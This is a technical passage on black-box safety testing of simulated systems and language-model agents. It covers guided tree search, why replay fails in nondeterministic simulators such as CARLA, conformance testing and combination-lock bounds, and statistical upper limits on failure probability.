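The number of possible inputs is a serious obstacle. Natella notes that active learning can fail to converge and suits only a modest set of inputs, so researchers have to write a translator for each protocol that turns a few abstract messages into real ones. The drone has only two inputs, gust and calm, but a simulator that accepts $2^{32}$ seeds would need a similar translator, which requires some control over the disturbances. Grouping the disturbances can also hide a failure if two in the same group affect the system differently.

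### Using the requirements as a guide

Written requirements can guide a search without access to the program. In *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements*, Sankur, Jéron and colleagues turn the requirements into a state machine that tracks the inputs and outputs of the system under test. At each step, their method looks for an input that leads closer to the goal however the system responds. If there is none, it looks for an input that could lead closer, depending on the response.

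Sankur and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to pass through ten rooms. Doors open only while the robot is in certain places, and any collision ends the run. The tester can see which room the robot is in and whether it is near a door, but not its exact position. They planted a fault in the ninth room, where the robot fails to go through an open door. Each method had 50 attempts of up to 10,000 runs each.

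| Method | Attempts that found the fault | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0% | – |
| Guided inputs without a tree | 0% | – |
| Tree search with a distance-based reward | 0% | – |
| Tree search with guided rollouts | 62.7% | 4,662 |
| Tree search with guidance in the tree and rollouts | 100% | 1,031 |

The unguided tree search used a distance that counts the steps left to the goal in the requirements, much like a miss distance, but this wasn't enough by itself. Guided inputs without a tree also failed, so in this test the search needed both the tree and the guidance. The ACAS X tests compared tree search only with unguided random sampling, so they couldn't separate the two effects. However, the robot is a single small example, and Sankur and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work.

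Guidance of this kind can also rule out the only path to the goal. Sankur and colleagues give an example in which only one input sequence succeeds, and its first input looks unhelpful based on the requirements. A search limited to recommended inputs would never find that sequence. Their tree search therefore uses only the recommended inputs for the first 30 visits to each node and then allows the rest. The tree also keeps different histories separate even when the requirements assign them the same state, so the guidance affects only the order of the search.

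### Learning from experts which situations are dangerous

Sometimes a tester has neither a good miss distance nor a probability for each disturbance. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had neither when they tested a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest cars. Each could change lanes, speed up, brake or do nothing, so there were 390,625 possible combinations at every step.

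They asked people to label situations from earlier runs as dangerous or safe, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network makes several predictions for each situation, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. A tree search then receives this reward at each step before the run ends:

$$(1 - \sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h,$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $h$ is a simpler measure based on the distance to the car ahead. When the predictions disagree, the variance is higher and the search relies more on $h$. The paper defines $h$ as the distance itself, which would reward larger gaps, so the program presumably reverses its sign.

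Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this with a search that used only $h$. They used a published set of rules for safe driving to measure the share of unsafe steps in the failures. In one of two starting situations, the median share rose from 21 to 32 per cent. In the other, the failures also contained more unsafe steps.

In another version, which used no human labels, a situation counted as critical if the car's own policy rated its best action far above the average one. This version requires access to the policy's internal ratings and brought little improvement. A car boxed in by traffic may have only one good action and still be safe, while the policy may rate all actions as equally bad when the car is about to crash.

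The search found failures that involved more dangerous driving, but the results don't show that it found failures sooner or more often. The reward also leaves out likelihood, so the search no longer looks for the most likely failure. People can label only the dangers they can see, and a drone hovering steadily with its counter at two looks as safe as one with its counter at zero. The variance doesn't protect against this, because it may be low even when the network learned its prediction from a wrong label.

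## When does replay fail to restore the state?

Replaying an action history restores the state only if every reset is identical, the tester's actions determine every random draw, and the program receives no other input while it runs. Large simulators often violate at least one of these conditions unintentionally. The search then stores its results under a history that can lead to more than one state.

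### Random numbers, threads and clocks

The simplest cause is a component with its own random number generator. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied a program that assigns lifts to passengers using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Their simulated building was deterministic, but the same passengers could get different lifts in different runs. Using the same random seed in every run would fix this, if the supplier allows it.

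Replay can also fail when several threads draw from a single seeded generator. Suppose the seed produces 0.63 and then 0.07, and the wind model creates a gust when it draws a number below 0.1. If the wind model draws first, it gets 0.63 and the air is calm, but if a sensor model in another thread draws first, the wind model gets 0.07 and creates a gust. The order depends on how the operating system schedules the threads, which can vary with what else the computer is doing.

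Thread order also affects ordinary arithmetic, because computers round fractions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that rounding alone doesn't make a program nondeterministic, since the same operations in the same order on the same hardware always give the same error. But a graphics processor splits a calculation among many cores and can combine their results in a different order on each run. A difference in the sixteenth digit matters if it changes a decision, such as whether a car brakes at this step or the next.

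Many driving simulators run on game engines, which often advance the physics by however long the previous frame took to compute. These variable time steps keep a game smooth on a slow computer. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the simulator calculates how far it moves in each step from its speed at the start of that step. The car stops after 10.25 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, and after 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. If the processor is busier during a replay, the same actions could therefore end in a collision instead of a near miss.

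Replay can also fail when a program reads the real clock. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of one computer that takes ten seconds to simulate a second of driving and another that takes two seconds. A controller that stops a calculation after a tenth of a real second may run out of time on the first computer but finish on the second.

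### Leftover memory and outside contact

Replay can fail to restore the state when some memory survives a reset, such as a cache, a file or a module that the reset function doesn't clear. In the gust example, suppose a reset restores the drone and the wind but not the controller's counter. If one run ends with two gusts, the next run starts with the counter at two, and a single gust brings the drone down. The search would report a failure with a path likelihood of 0.1, a hundred times that of the most likely real failure. Replaying the same history after a run that ended in calm would not make the drone fall.

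A simulator may also download a map or query a weather service, and the data it receives can change between runs. Chance and colleagues also mention single-bit errors in the hardware's memory, for example from background radiation, which become a concern over thousands of hours of simulation. Error-correcting memory removes most of that risk.

### How often do driving simulators diverge?

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. They scripted six scenarios at a T-junction in which cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, and ran each 1,000 times with a fixed time step. The scenarios used no self-driving software. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processors to up to 95 per cent. The table shows the largest standard deviation of any car's or pedestrian's position across the runs.

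| Scenario | All results | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, with a collision | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

Chance and colleagues set a limit of 1 centimetre, which the simulator met only under the restrictions in the last column. A stress test loses little by stopping at a collision if that collision is the failure it is meant to find. But in one scenario, a car not involved in the collision also began to vary between runs five seconds later. A run that continues after two background vehicles collide may therefore become unrepeatable for the vehicle under test.

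A standard deviation can hide rare outliers. In a pilot experiment, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. Three errors of 10 centimetres would give a standard deviation of only about half a centimetre, which is within the 1-centimetre limit. A tester who relies on replay should therefore look at the worst run.

Differences of a few centimetres matter most if they change the result of a test. A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated driving tests ten times each in CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG. Osikowicz and colleagues did the same with a published set of CARLA scenarios and with generated scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

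| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane-keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
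| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The two studies count flaky tests differently. Amini and colleagues report figures for whichever safety requirement changed most often between pass and fail. Osikowicz and colleagues count any change in the number of violations, so a test is also flaky if the car hits one vehicle in one run and two in the next. The rates still vary widely, depending on the simulator, the driving system and the amount of traffic, so a rate measured on one setup is a poor guide to the rate on another.

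Osikowicz and colleagues also compared pairs of runs step by step. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, 71 of 1,500 did. They attribute the divergence to how the simulators set up a scenario. That is plausible, but if the first observations match and the second ones differ, the cause could be either a hidden difference in the starting state or randomness in the first step. In 124 of the CARLA scenarios, all ten runs still produced the same violations, so a replay that diverges from the original run can often still reproduce its test result.

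The problem persists in newer software. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of an identical simulation gave varying results, even without sensor noise. It traces the variation to a nondeterministic solver in the car's controller and to simulator modules that exchange messages without waiting for one another.

### What an unfaithful replay does to the search

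If each step independently has probability $r$ of differing from the original run, a replay of $m$ steps is faithful with probability $(1-r)^m$. With $r$ at 1 per cent, a 50-step replay is faithful about 60 per cent of the time. For it to be faithful 95 per cent of the time, $r$ has to be about 0.1 per cent.

Replay errors would affect the 2015 version of the tree search more than the 2018 version. In the 2018 version, the tree is only about four steps deep, so the search would return to its deepest nodes correctly 96 per cent of the time and its averages would be nearly right. However, the 50-step failure it reports at the end would recur in only about 60 per cent of replays. The 2015 version replays up to 49 steps before each trial, so towards the end of a run about four trials in ten would start from the wrong state. The formula doesn't fit CARLA, where runs diverge almost at once and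 a short history is hardly more reliable than a long one.

When replay is unfaithful, a node averages the results of several states, as with aliasing. In the gust example, suppose the tester's seeds control the wind, but the controller detects gusts through a sensor with an unseeded random number generator. The sensor misses one gust in ten and reports calm, which resets the counter. The table shows the states that the history "gust, gust" can then lead to.

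| What the sensor did | Counter | Share of replays | Chance of a fall by step five |
|---|---|---|---|
| detected both gusts | 2 | 81% | 0.09 |
| missed only the first | 1 | 9% | 0.0081 |
| missed the second | 0 | 10% | 0.0007 |
| average stored at the node | – | – | 0.074 |

The branch still looks promising by this average, so the search would work. The damage is greater when the dangerous state is the rare one, because the many poor results then outweigh the few good ones.

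The path likelihood also becomes wrong, because it leaves out whatever the tester doesn't control. Three gusts have a path likelihood of 0.001, but the drone falls in only 73 per cent of replays, so the true probability is 0.00073. That error is small, but if a run ends in failure in only one replay in 100, its path likelihood overstates the probability of that failure a hundredfold. The search is likely to report such failures, because it keeps the best of thousands of runs without checking whether the result was due to chance.

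A failure that doesn't recur on replay can still be real. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets vanished under the car. In some of the other tests, the car spun around or hit another vehicle in only some runs. A real car's software also has to cope with small differences in timing, so a crash in three runs out of ten deserves investigation. But the tester should report that the sequence of disturbances led to a crash in three runs out of ten, not that it causes a crash.

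### How to check replay

AST Toolbox checks its best runs only after a search, when a bad replay will already have affected every node, so it is better to check replay before the search. The following procedure combines advice from Chance and colleagues and from Osikowicz and colleagues with a test for leftover memory.

1. Store a varied set of histories, including long ones, near misses and failures. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest at least 30 scenarios.
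2. Replay each one at least ten times, starting the program afresh each time. At five minutes per run, 30 scenarios take 25 hours.
3. Record everything the simulator returns at every step, without rounding it, and find the first step at which two replays differ.
4. Run a long history that ends in failure, reset the simulator without restarting the program, and replay a short history. If the result differs from that of a fresh start, something has survived the reset.
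5. Repeat the check with the processors as busy as they will be during the search, and on every type of computer that the search will use.

The first difference between runs is a clue to the cause. If the simulator's output changes first, the fault is probably in the simulator. If the system under test receives identical inputs but responds differently, it has its own source of randomness or began with different memory. Osikowicz and colleagues use the same rule, though one passage of their paper reverses it. Differences that always begin at the same step suggest a particular event, such as a collision, while differences that begin at varying steps suggest thread timing.

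The comparison has to use a measure that detects every change. Osikowicz and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, so full throttle and half throttle would count as identical when the wheels are straight. Subtracting the raw values avoids this.

A fully closed simulator returns so little information that the check can miss differences in hidden state. If a reset leaves the drone's counter at one instead of zero, a replay that starts with a calm step clears the counter and looks normal, but a replay of two gusts causes an unexpected fall. Histories that lead to failures or near misses are therefore the most useful to replay, because their results are the most sensitive to the state.

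Ten replays are also too few to catch rare divergences. If three runs in 1,000 diverge, as in the pilot by Chance and colleagues, even 100 replays have a 74 per cent chance of showing no divergence. Replays that all match on one computer may still diverge on another. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 ordinary software tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky, and only 62 of them gave varying results on the new hardware.

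### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to remove the randomness at its source by fixing the time step, seeding every random number generator, making the modules wait for one another and running fewer programs at once. All of these can slow the simulation. They also may not be enough, since Chance and colleagues had already fixed the time step in CARLA when they measured deviations of up to 59 centimetres. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a busy machine, but tying it to a single processor core gave only a 2 per cent improvement.

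Restarting the program before every run clears its leftover memory but not any files it has written. A 30-second restart adds about 17 hours to a search of 2,000 runs.

A snapshot restores a node's state directly, so it can work even when a replay would take a different path. It has to include every module's memory and the position of every random number generator. A tester who can't open a module may still be able to save the whole virtual machine it runs in. The 2018 search adds one node per run, so saving a one-gigabyte snapshot for each of 2,000 runs would take two terabytes. A snapshot can't turn back the real clock or restore a remote server, and anything random after the restored point stays random.

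Another option is to replay the messages between modules, as *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did. It saved the messages that a driving system's modules exchanged during full simulations, then fed them to the planning module alone. This reproduced the same 658 collision failures deterministically and cut reproduction time by 44 to 78 per cent. The method is good for debugging a failure that the search has already found, but it can't extend a history with new disturbances, because the recorded messages describe only what happened in the original run. A tester with a closed binary may also be unable to intercept the messages.

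If the randomness has to stay, the search can run each history several times and use the average result or the share of runs that fail. Ten repeats turn 2,000 runs into 20,000. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. For lane-keeping in BeamNG, repetition raised the number of failing tests from 240 to 669, but it also used ten times as much simulation, which could have gone to new tests.

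Some of their other counts are hard to explain by repetition. For keeping a distance from other cars in CARLA, they report 645 failing tests with repeats and none without. If failures are rare enough that 1,000 tests run once each produce none, running each test ten times should produce far fewer than 645 failing tests. Repetition probably helps, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

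Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's results would vary. On three setups, the classifiers' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were 82 to 96 per cent. A search could use such predictions to repeat only the tests whose results are likely to vary.

*Chance nodes* keep the different outcomes of an action apart instead of averaging them. Below each seed, the tree has a branch for every outcome found during the search. The 2015 algorithm of Lee and colleagues already contains a rule for this, which allows a new outcome while the number of known ones is below $k' N(h,a)^{\alpha'}$, the same form as the limit on new seeds. They switched the rule off by setting $k' = 1$ and $\alpha' = 0$, because a seed in a deterministic simulator has only one outcome.

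Switching the rule back on isn't enough, because the 2015 code labels an outcome with the history and the new seed, so two outcomes of the same seed would share a label. The label has to include something the simulator returned, such as an observation, and outcomes that look the same will still share a label. The rule also sometimes picks a stored outcome to explore further, which requires a snapshot of that outcome. Without snapshots, the search has to replay the history and follow whichever outcome occurs. Each extra branch also leaves fewer runs for the others. With about six visits per seed at the root, two equally common outcomes would get about three each.

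Shortening an input that fails unreliably can make the failure easier to reproduce. *Delta debugging* repeatedly removes parts of a failing input and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. With a random simulator, one run isn't enough to tell whether the failure remains, so Valle and colleagues repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. To save time, they first try removals without full checking and confirm them later. In tests of both the lift program and a small mobile robot, the shortened inputs often failed more reliably than the originals, presumably because runs with fewer steps have fewer chances to diverge.

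### When is a transcript the whole history?

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model reads and writes text and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. When an agent is the system under test, the tester's actions are the user's messages and any simulated tool results. The *transcript* contains these messages and results and everything the model has written.

A language model keeps no memory between calls. On each call, it receives the transcript and computes a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. So if the model and its settings don't change, the transcript is the complete state of a plain conversation. The tester can read, save and edit the transcript, so they don't need to replay anything. It also doesn't matter whether the model would repeat its earlier answers, because the transcript includes them.

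The transcript is no longer enough to restore the state once the agent can change something outside it. For example, an agent might write "the tests are slow, skip them" in a notes file that it keeps between sessions. If the tester starts a new conversation without deleting the file, the transcript is empty, as it was before the first session, but the agent may behave differently once it reads the notes. Edited code, database entries and programs still running in the background cause the same problem, as does any software that shortens a long transcript before the model sees it.

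When an agent keeps memory between tasks, a history meant to fix its state has to start at the last point where the tester cleared that memory. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines web agents that learn from one task to the next. Such an agent's result on the tenth task can depend on the previous nine. The state of the websites can also differ from run to run, and clearing the agent's memory doesn't restore it.

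### Models that answer differently each time

To reproduce a whole run instead of loading its transcript, the tester needs the model to repeat its choices. Models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token.

In practice, temperature zero doesn't make runs identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each agent ten times on the same tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 18.2 and 21.4 per cent of them and another between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent. These ranges understate how often the outcome on an individual task changes between runs. If an agent had an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs would both score around 50 but disagree on about half of the tasks.

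*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) repeats an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on a different word. Even if this happened at only one in 100,000 tokens, a run of 50,000 tokens would be faithful about 61 per cent of the time, much like the 50-step simulation.

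*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how accuracy varies with the number of GPUs, the batch size and the number format. For one small reasoning model on competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size. A more precise 16-bit format brought the variation close to zero for some models, but not for that one.

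Setting the temperature to zero can also change the system under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at temperature one and 20.4 per cent at zero. A tester who lowered the temperature to make replay easier would be testing a weaker agent than the one people use. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero made no significant difference.

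A better solution is to keep the normal temperature, seed the random choices and make the arithmetic repeatable. *Batch-invariant* computation makes the arithmetic repeatable by fixing the order of additions whatever the batch size, but it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's output fell by 56 per cent when a single request in a batch needed it. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each computation to a constant size and ties the random choices to the individual request. It produced between 15 and 324 per cent more text per second than batch-invariant computation while remaining deterministic. Both approaches need control of the server, so a tester who reaches a model over the internet depends on the provider to offer them.

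Replay requires controlling the environment as carefully as the model. *ContractBench* (2026) gives its agents a virtual clock, seeds all the randomness in the tasks and stores a short fingerprint of each run, so that a tester can tell whether two runs were the same. Even at temperature zero, results varied across three runs of some tasks, mostly those with tight time limits, though they hardly varied on 25 of the 33 tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) replaces email, calendars and other services with ten simulated tools that always give the same output for the same input, so any variation must come from the model.

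*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that no existing framework manages randomness across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside services together. Testers therefore have to combine partial measures, such as loading the saved transcript, restoring files and stored memory from a snapshot, simulating the outside services, and treating the model's next answer as a chance node. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measures how widely results spread by using 52 runs of a single coding task for each combination it tests. Simulating outside services also matters for safety, because a reset cannot recall an email that an agent has sent to a real person.

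## What does it show when no failure is found?

A failure that recurs on every replay proves that the simulated system can fail. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Perhaps no sequence of disturbances leads to a failure, or perhaps the search stopped too early. The tree search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and we can't tell from its results which explanation holds for any of them.

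A tester can conclude more from finding no failure by adding an assumption. Assuming a limit on the size of the hidden state may let the tester rule out failures altogether. Assuming that the disturbance model is right lets the tester put an upper limit on how often failures happen.

### Machines that no finite test can tell apart

The theory of testing closed systems mostly concerns *finite state machines*, which have a fixed number of states and a fixed set of inputs. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to a state that depends only on the input and the current state. The drone's controller is a finite state machine whose states are the four counter values and whose inputs are gust and calm.

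Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no experiment can identify a machine with hidden state if the tester does not know a limit on its number of states. After any experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but behaves differently on further inputs. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short version of the argument. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine can behave correctly for $N$ inputs and then fail. For example, a drone controller that cuts the motors only after six gusts in a row would pass every possible five-step test.

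The problem disappears if the tester cares only about runs of a fixed length. The gust example has only 28 possible five-step runs, so a tester who sets the wind can try them all and know for certain whether the drone can fall within five steps. With 50 steps there are trillions of possible runs. A tester who can only choose seeds has about $10^{48}$ histories to try even for five steps, and doesn't know which of them produce the same wind.

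### The combination lock

A *combination lock* is the standard example of a machine that is hard to test. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes it as a line of states. In each state, one input moves the machine forward and every other input sends it back to the start. The machine reaches the last state, which is the failure, only after it receives the full code. The drone's controller is a small combination lock whose code is three gusts in a row.

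Suppose a machine works like a combination lock and fails only when it receives its six-digit code. It needs only seven states, but there are a million possible codes. If a tester has entered fewer than a million digits without seeing a failure, at least one code has not been tried, and a machine with that code would have responded exactly like one that never fails. Peled and colleagues use this argument to prove that ruling out a failure in a machine with up to $n$ states and $p$ inputs can take on the order of $p^{n-1}$ inputs, whatever strategy the tester uses.

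The proof assumes that the lock gives no sign of progress. If the simulator returned a miss distance that counted the missing digits, the tester could find the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts. A search that finds nothing is therefore more convincing if its miss distance would have shrunk as the search got closer to a failure. The tester usually can't check this, because it depends on a failure that nobody has seen.

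### Assuming a limit on the number of states

*Conformance testing* checks whether a closed machine behaves as its specification requires. Vasilevskii and Chow independently developed the best-known technique, the *W-method*, in the 1970s. It brings the machine to each state in the specification, tries every short sequence of inputs from there, and then applies inputs that identify the resulting state. For the drone, one more gust and two more gusts are enough to tell the flying states apart.

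*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a machine passes these tests and has no more states than the specification, its outputs match the specification on every input sequence, including those not tested. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the specification.

The tester pays heavily for allowing the machine to have more states than the specification, because the short sequences in the middle of each test then have to be longer. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of how uncertain the tester is about the black box. If the specification has $l$ states, the machine may have up to $n$, and there are $p$ inputs, Peled and colleagues put the cost at the order of

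$$l^2\, n\, p^{\,n-l+1}.$$

The table applies this formula to the drone's controller, with $l = 4$ and $p = 2$, and ignores any constant factor. Each row allows for one more hidden yes-or-no variable, which can double the number of states.

| Extra yes-or-no variables | States allowed | Order of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 128 |
| 1 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 32 | 275 billion |
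| 4 | 64 | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ |

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that such methods are still far more efficient than an exhaustive search. But four extra bits are enough to make testing the drone this way impractical, and real software stores many more. Vaandrager and Melse are somewhat surprised that these guarantees are popular, since a tester with a closed system usually has no sensible way to justify a small limit.

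Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, about how far away the extra states are. The tester first lists input sequences that together reach every state in the specification. The assumption is that every state of the real machine can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most $k$ more inputs. This allows for many more states, because the number within reach grows exponentially with $k$. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already give a guarantee under this assumption, so some existing test suites are stronger than their designers claimed. Three other well-known methods don't always give this guarantee.

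An assumption about distance is easier to defend than one about the number of states, because a programming mistake often shows up soon after an ordinary situation. But the assumption fails for a long combination lock, where a fault might need six particular inputs after the last familiar state. Tests designed for $k = 2$ can miss such a fault.

### Black-box checking

Conformance testing needs a specification of everything the system does. A safety tester often has only a requirement, such as "the drone must not fall." Peled and colleagues designed *black-box checking* for this situation. They assume that the system is deterministic and has at most $n$ states, and that the tester knows its possible inputs and can always reset it. The tester returns to an earlier point by resetting the system and repeating the inputs, as in a search over action histories.

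The method combines automata learning with conformance testing:

1. The program runs experiments and builds a model of the system from the responses.
2. It calculates whether the model can violate the requirement.
3. If so, it tries the predicted sequence on the real system. A violation there is a genuine failure. Otherwise the model was wrong, and the program corrects it and returns to step 2.
4. If the model can't violate the requirement, the program runs conformance tests, allowing for one more state at a time. Any mismatch corrects the model. If there is no mismatch by the time it has allowed for $n$ states, it declares the system correct.

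If the system has a failure, the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the system's actual number of states. If it has none, the program also has to rule out every larger machine up to the limit, which adds time that grows exponentially with the difference between the limit and the actual number.

A tester who doesn't know any limit on the system's size can run the method for as long as time permits. According to Peled and colleagues, if it finds no failure, either the system meets the requirement, or both the system and its shortest failing sequence are larger than a bound that depends on the time spent. A search over seeds doesn't give even this guarantee, because it doesn't work through the possibilities systematically.

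Combination locks are extreme cases. Peled and colleagues show that in almost all machines with randomly chosen connections, a test of polynomial length finds any error. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers don't connect states at random. Counters, timers and passwords behave rather like locks, and the drone's controller fails because of a counter.

Practical results are better than the worst case suggests. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, evaluated the method on 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. Where a program could learn the full model, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3 per cent of the queries needed to learn the full model first. The method also found 96 per cent of the violations in a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, some of which were too large to learn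 completely.

These experiments used simulated copies of the systems, which made learning much faster. Learning one secure-login protocol took about 40 seconds on the simulated copy but two days on the real software, with about half of that time spent testing the final model. The protocol models also came from earlier automata learning, so the benchmark lacked any behaviour that the earlier learning had missed. Pellen and colleagues conclude that a tester can never be sure of a learned model without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions. They suggest judging black-box checking by how quickly it finds bugs.

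### What random runs can establish

Random sampling can't show that a failure is impossible, but it can limit how probable a failure is without any assumption about the number of hidden states. If a random run fails with probability $q$, then $N$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-q)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit after $N$ clean runs:

$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

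A thousand clean runs therefore support a limit of about 0.3 per cent on the probability of failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The 95 per cent figure describes how reliable the procedure is, not the chance that the system is safe. If the true probability of failure were above the limit, fewer than one set of runs in twenty would be clean.

In the gust example, the true failure probability is 0.0028, so the probability of seeing no falls in 1,000 random runs is $0.9972^{1000}$, or about 6 per cent. A tester who saw no falls could correctly say that the drone falls in fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs, but would be wrong to say that it never falls. It would take 1,643 runs to reduce the probability of seeing no falls to 1 per cent.

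The limit applies only under the disturbance model that produced the runs. If real gusts blow with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the drone falls in 2.1 per cent of five-step runs, about seven times the limit the tester reported. More runs with the old model would make the limit tighter but not more accurate. The limit also covers only the starting situations in the sample.

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, use the same calculation to find where a system is safe, rather than how often it fails. They take a region of states and draw starting points from it independently. If no run ends in a failure, they call the region "almost safe", meaning that at most a share $\epsilon$ of its sample points lead out of it at the next step. For confidence $1-\beta$, the number of runs has to satisfy

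$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this takes 2,995 runs. But Weng and colleagues assume that the tester can observe every state of interest. A tester who saw only the wind would place drone states with counter values of one and two at the same point in the region, although only one of those states is a single gust away from a fall.

### Why an adaptive search gives no such limit

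The $3/N$ formula holds only for runs drawn independently from the disturbance model. An adaptive search chooses later runs based on earlier ones, so 2,000 runs of tree search are not 2,000 independent samples. Weng and colleagues make the related point that testing only the worst cases gives a different failure rate from ordinary random sampling.

The mistake can be large, as in the example of the drone flying past a wall, where the miss distance misled the search. If both wind directions are equally likely, 0.5 per cent of random runs end in a crash, but a tree search of 2,000 runs had a 92 per cent chance of finding none. A tester who found none and applied the formula would report an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on the crash rate, less than a third of the true rate.

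Part of a tree search can still support an upper limit on the probability of failure. In the 2018 version, the roughly 320 runs that each introduce a new seed at the root are entirely random, and their timing doesn't depend on earlier results. If none of them finds a failure, the upper limit is about 0.9 per cent. That is weaker than the 0.15 per cent from 2,000 random runs, and it would apply to each aircraft encounter where no failure was found only if the 2018 version produced the published results.

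It is simpler to use the adaptive search only to look for failures, and to set aside a fixed number of ordinary random runs to estimate how common they are.

### Estimating the failure probability with fewer runs

Importance sampling doesn't have to depend on the state. The tester can draw whole runs from a single altered distribution and give run $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is its probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the altered one. If $F$ is the set of runs that failed, the estimate from $N$ runs is

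$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in F} w_i.$$

Suppose a fair coin again decides between gust and calm at each step of the drone's flight. The run "gust, gust, gust" has probability 0.125 under the coin and 0.001 in the wind model, so each occurrence counts as 0.008 of a fall. The true value is 0.0028, and an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.0002. Ordinary sampling would need about 81,000 runs for the same precision.

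This requires control of the disturbances and knowledge of their probabilities, which a tester limited to seeds doesn't have. Also, if the distribution is poorly chosen, the tester may almost never draw the runs that lead to a particular kind of failure, so most estimates will leave that failure out and be too low.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, try to save runs by fitting a statistical model that predicts which inputs fail. The real system has to report only pass or fail. In each round, the program chooses three new inputs to test:

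- an input where the model is most uncertain, to look for new failures
- an input near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, to locate the boundary more precisely
- an input from a predicted failure region, drawn according to how likely it is in operation.

For a deterministic system, the program then estimates the failure probability from the model's predictions over a grid of inputs, weighting each prediction by how likely its input is. Evaluating the model takes little compute, so the grid can have 250,000 points even though the real system has been run only a few hundred times.

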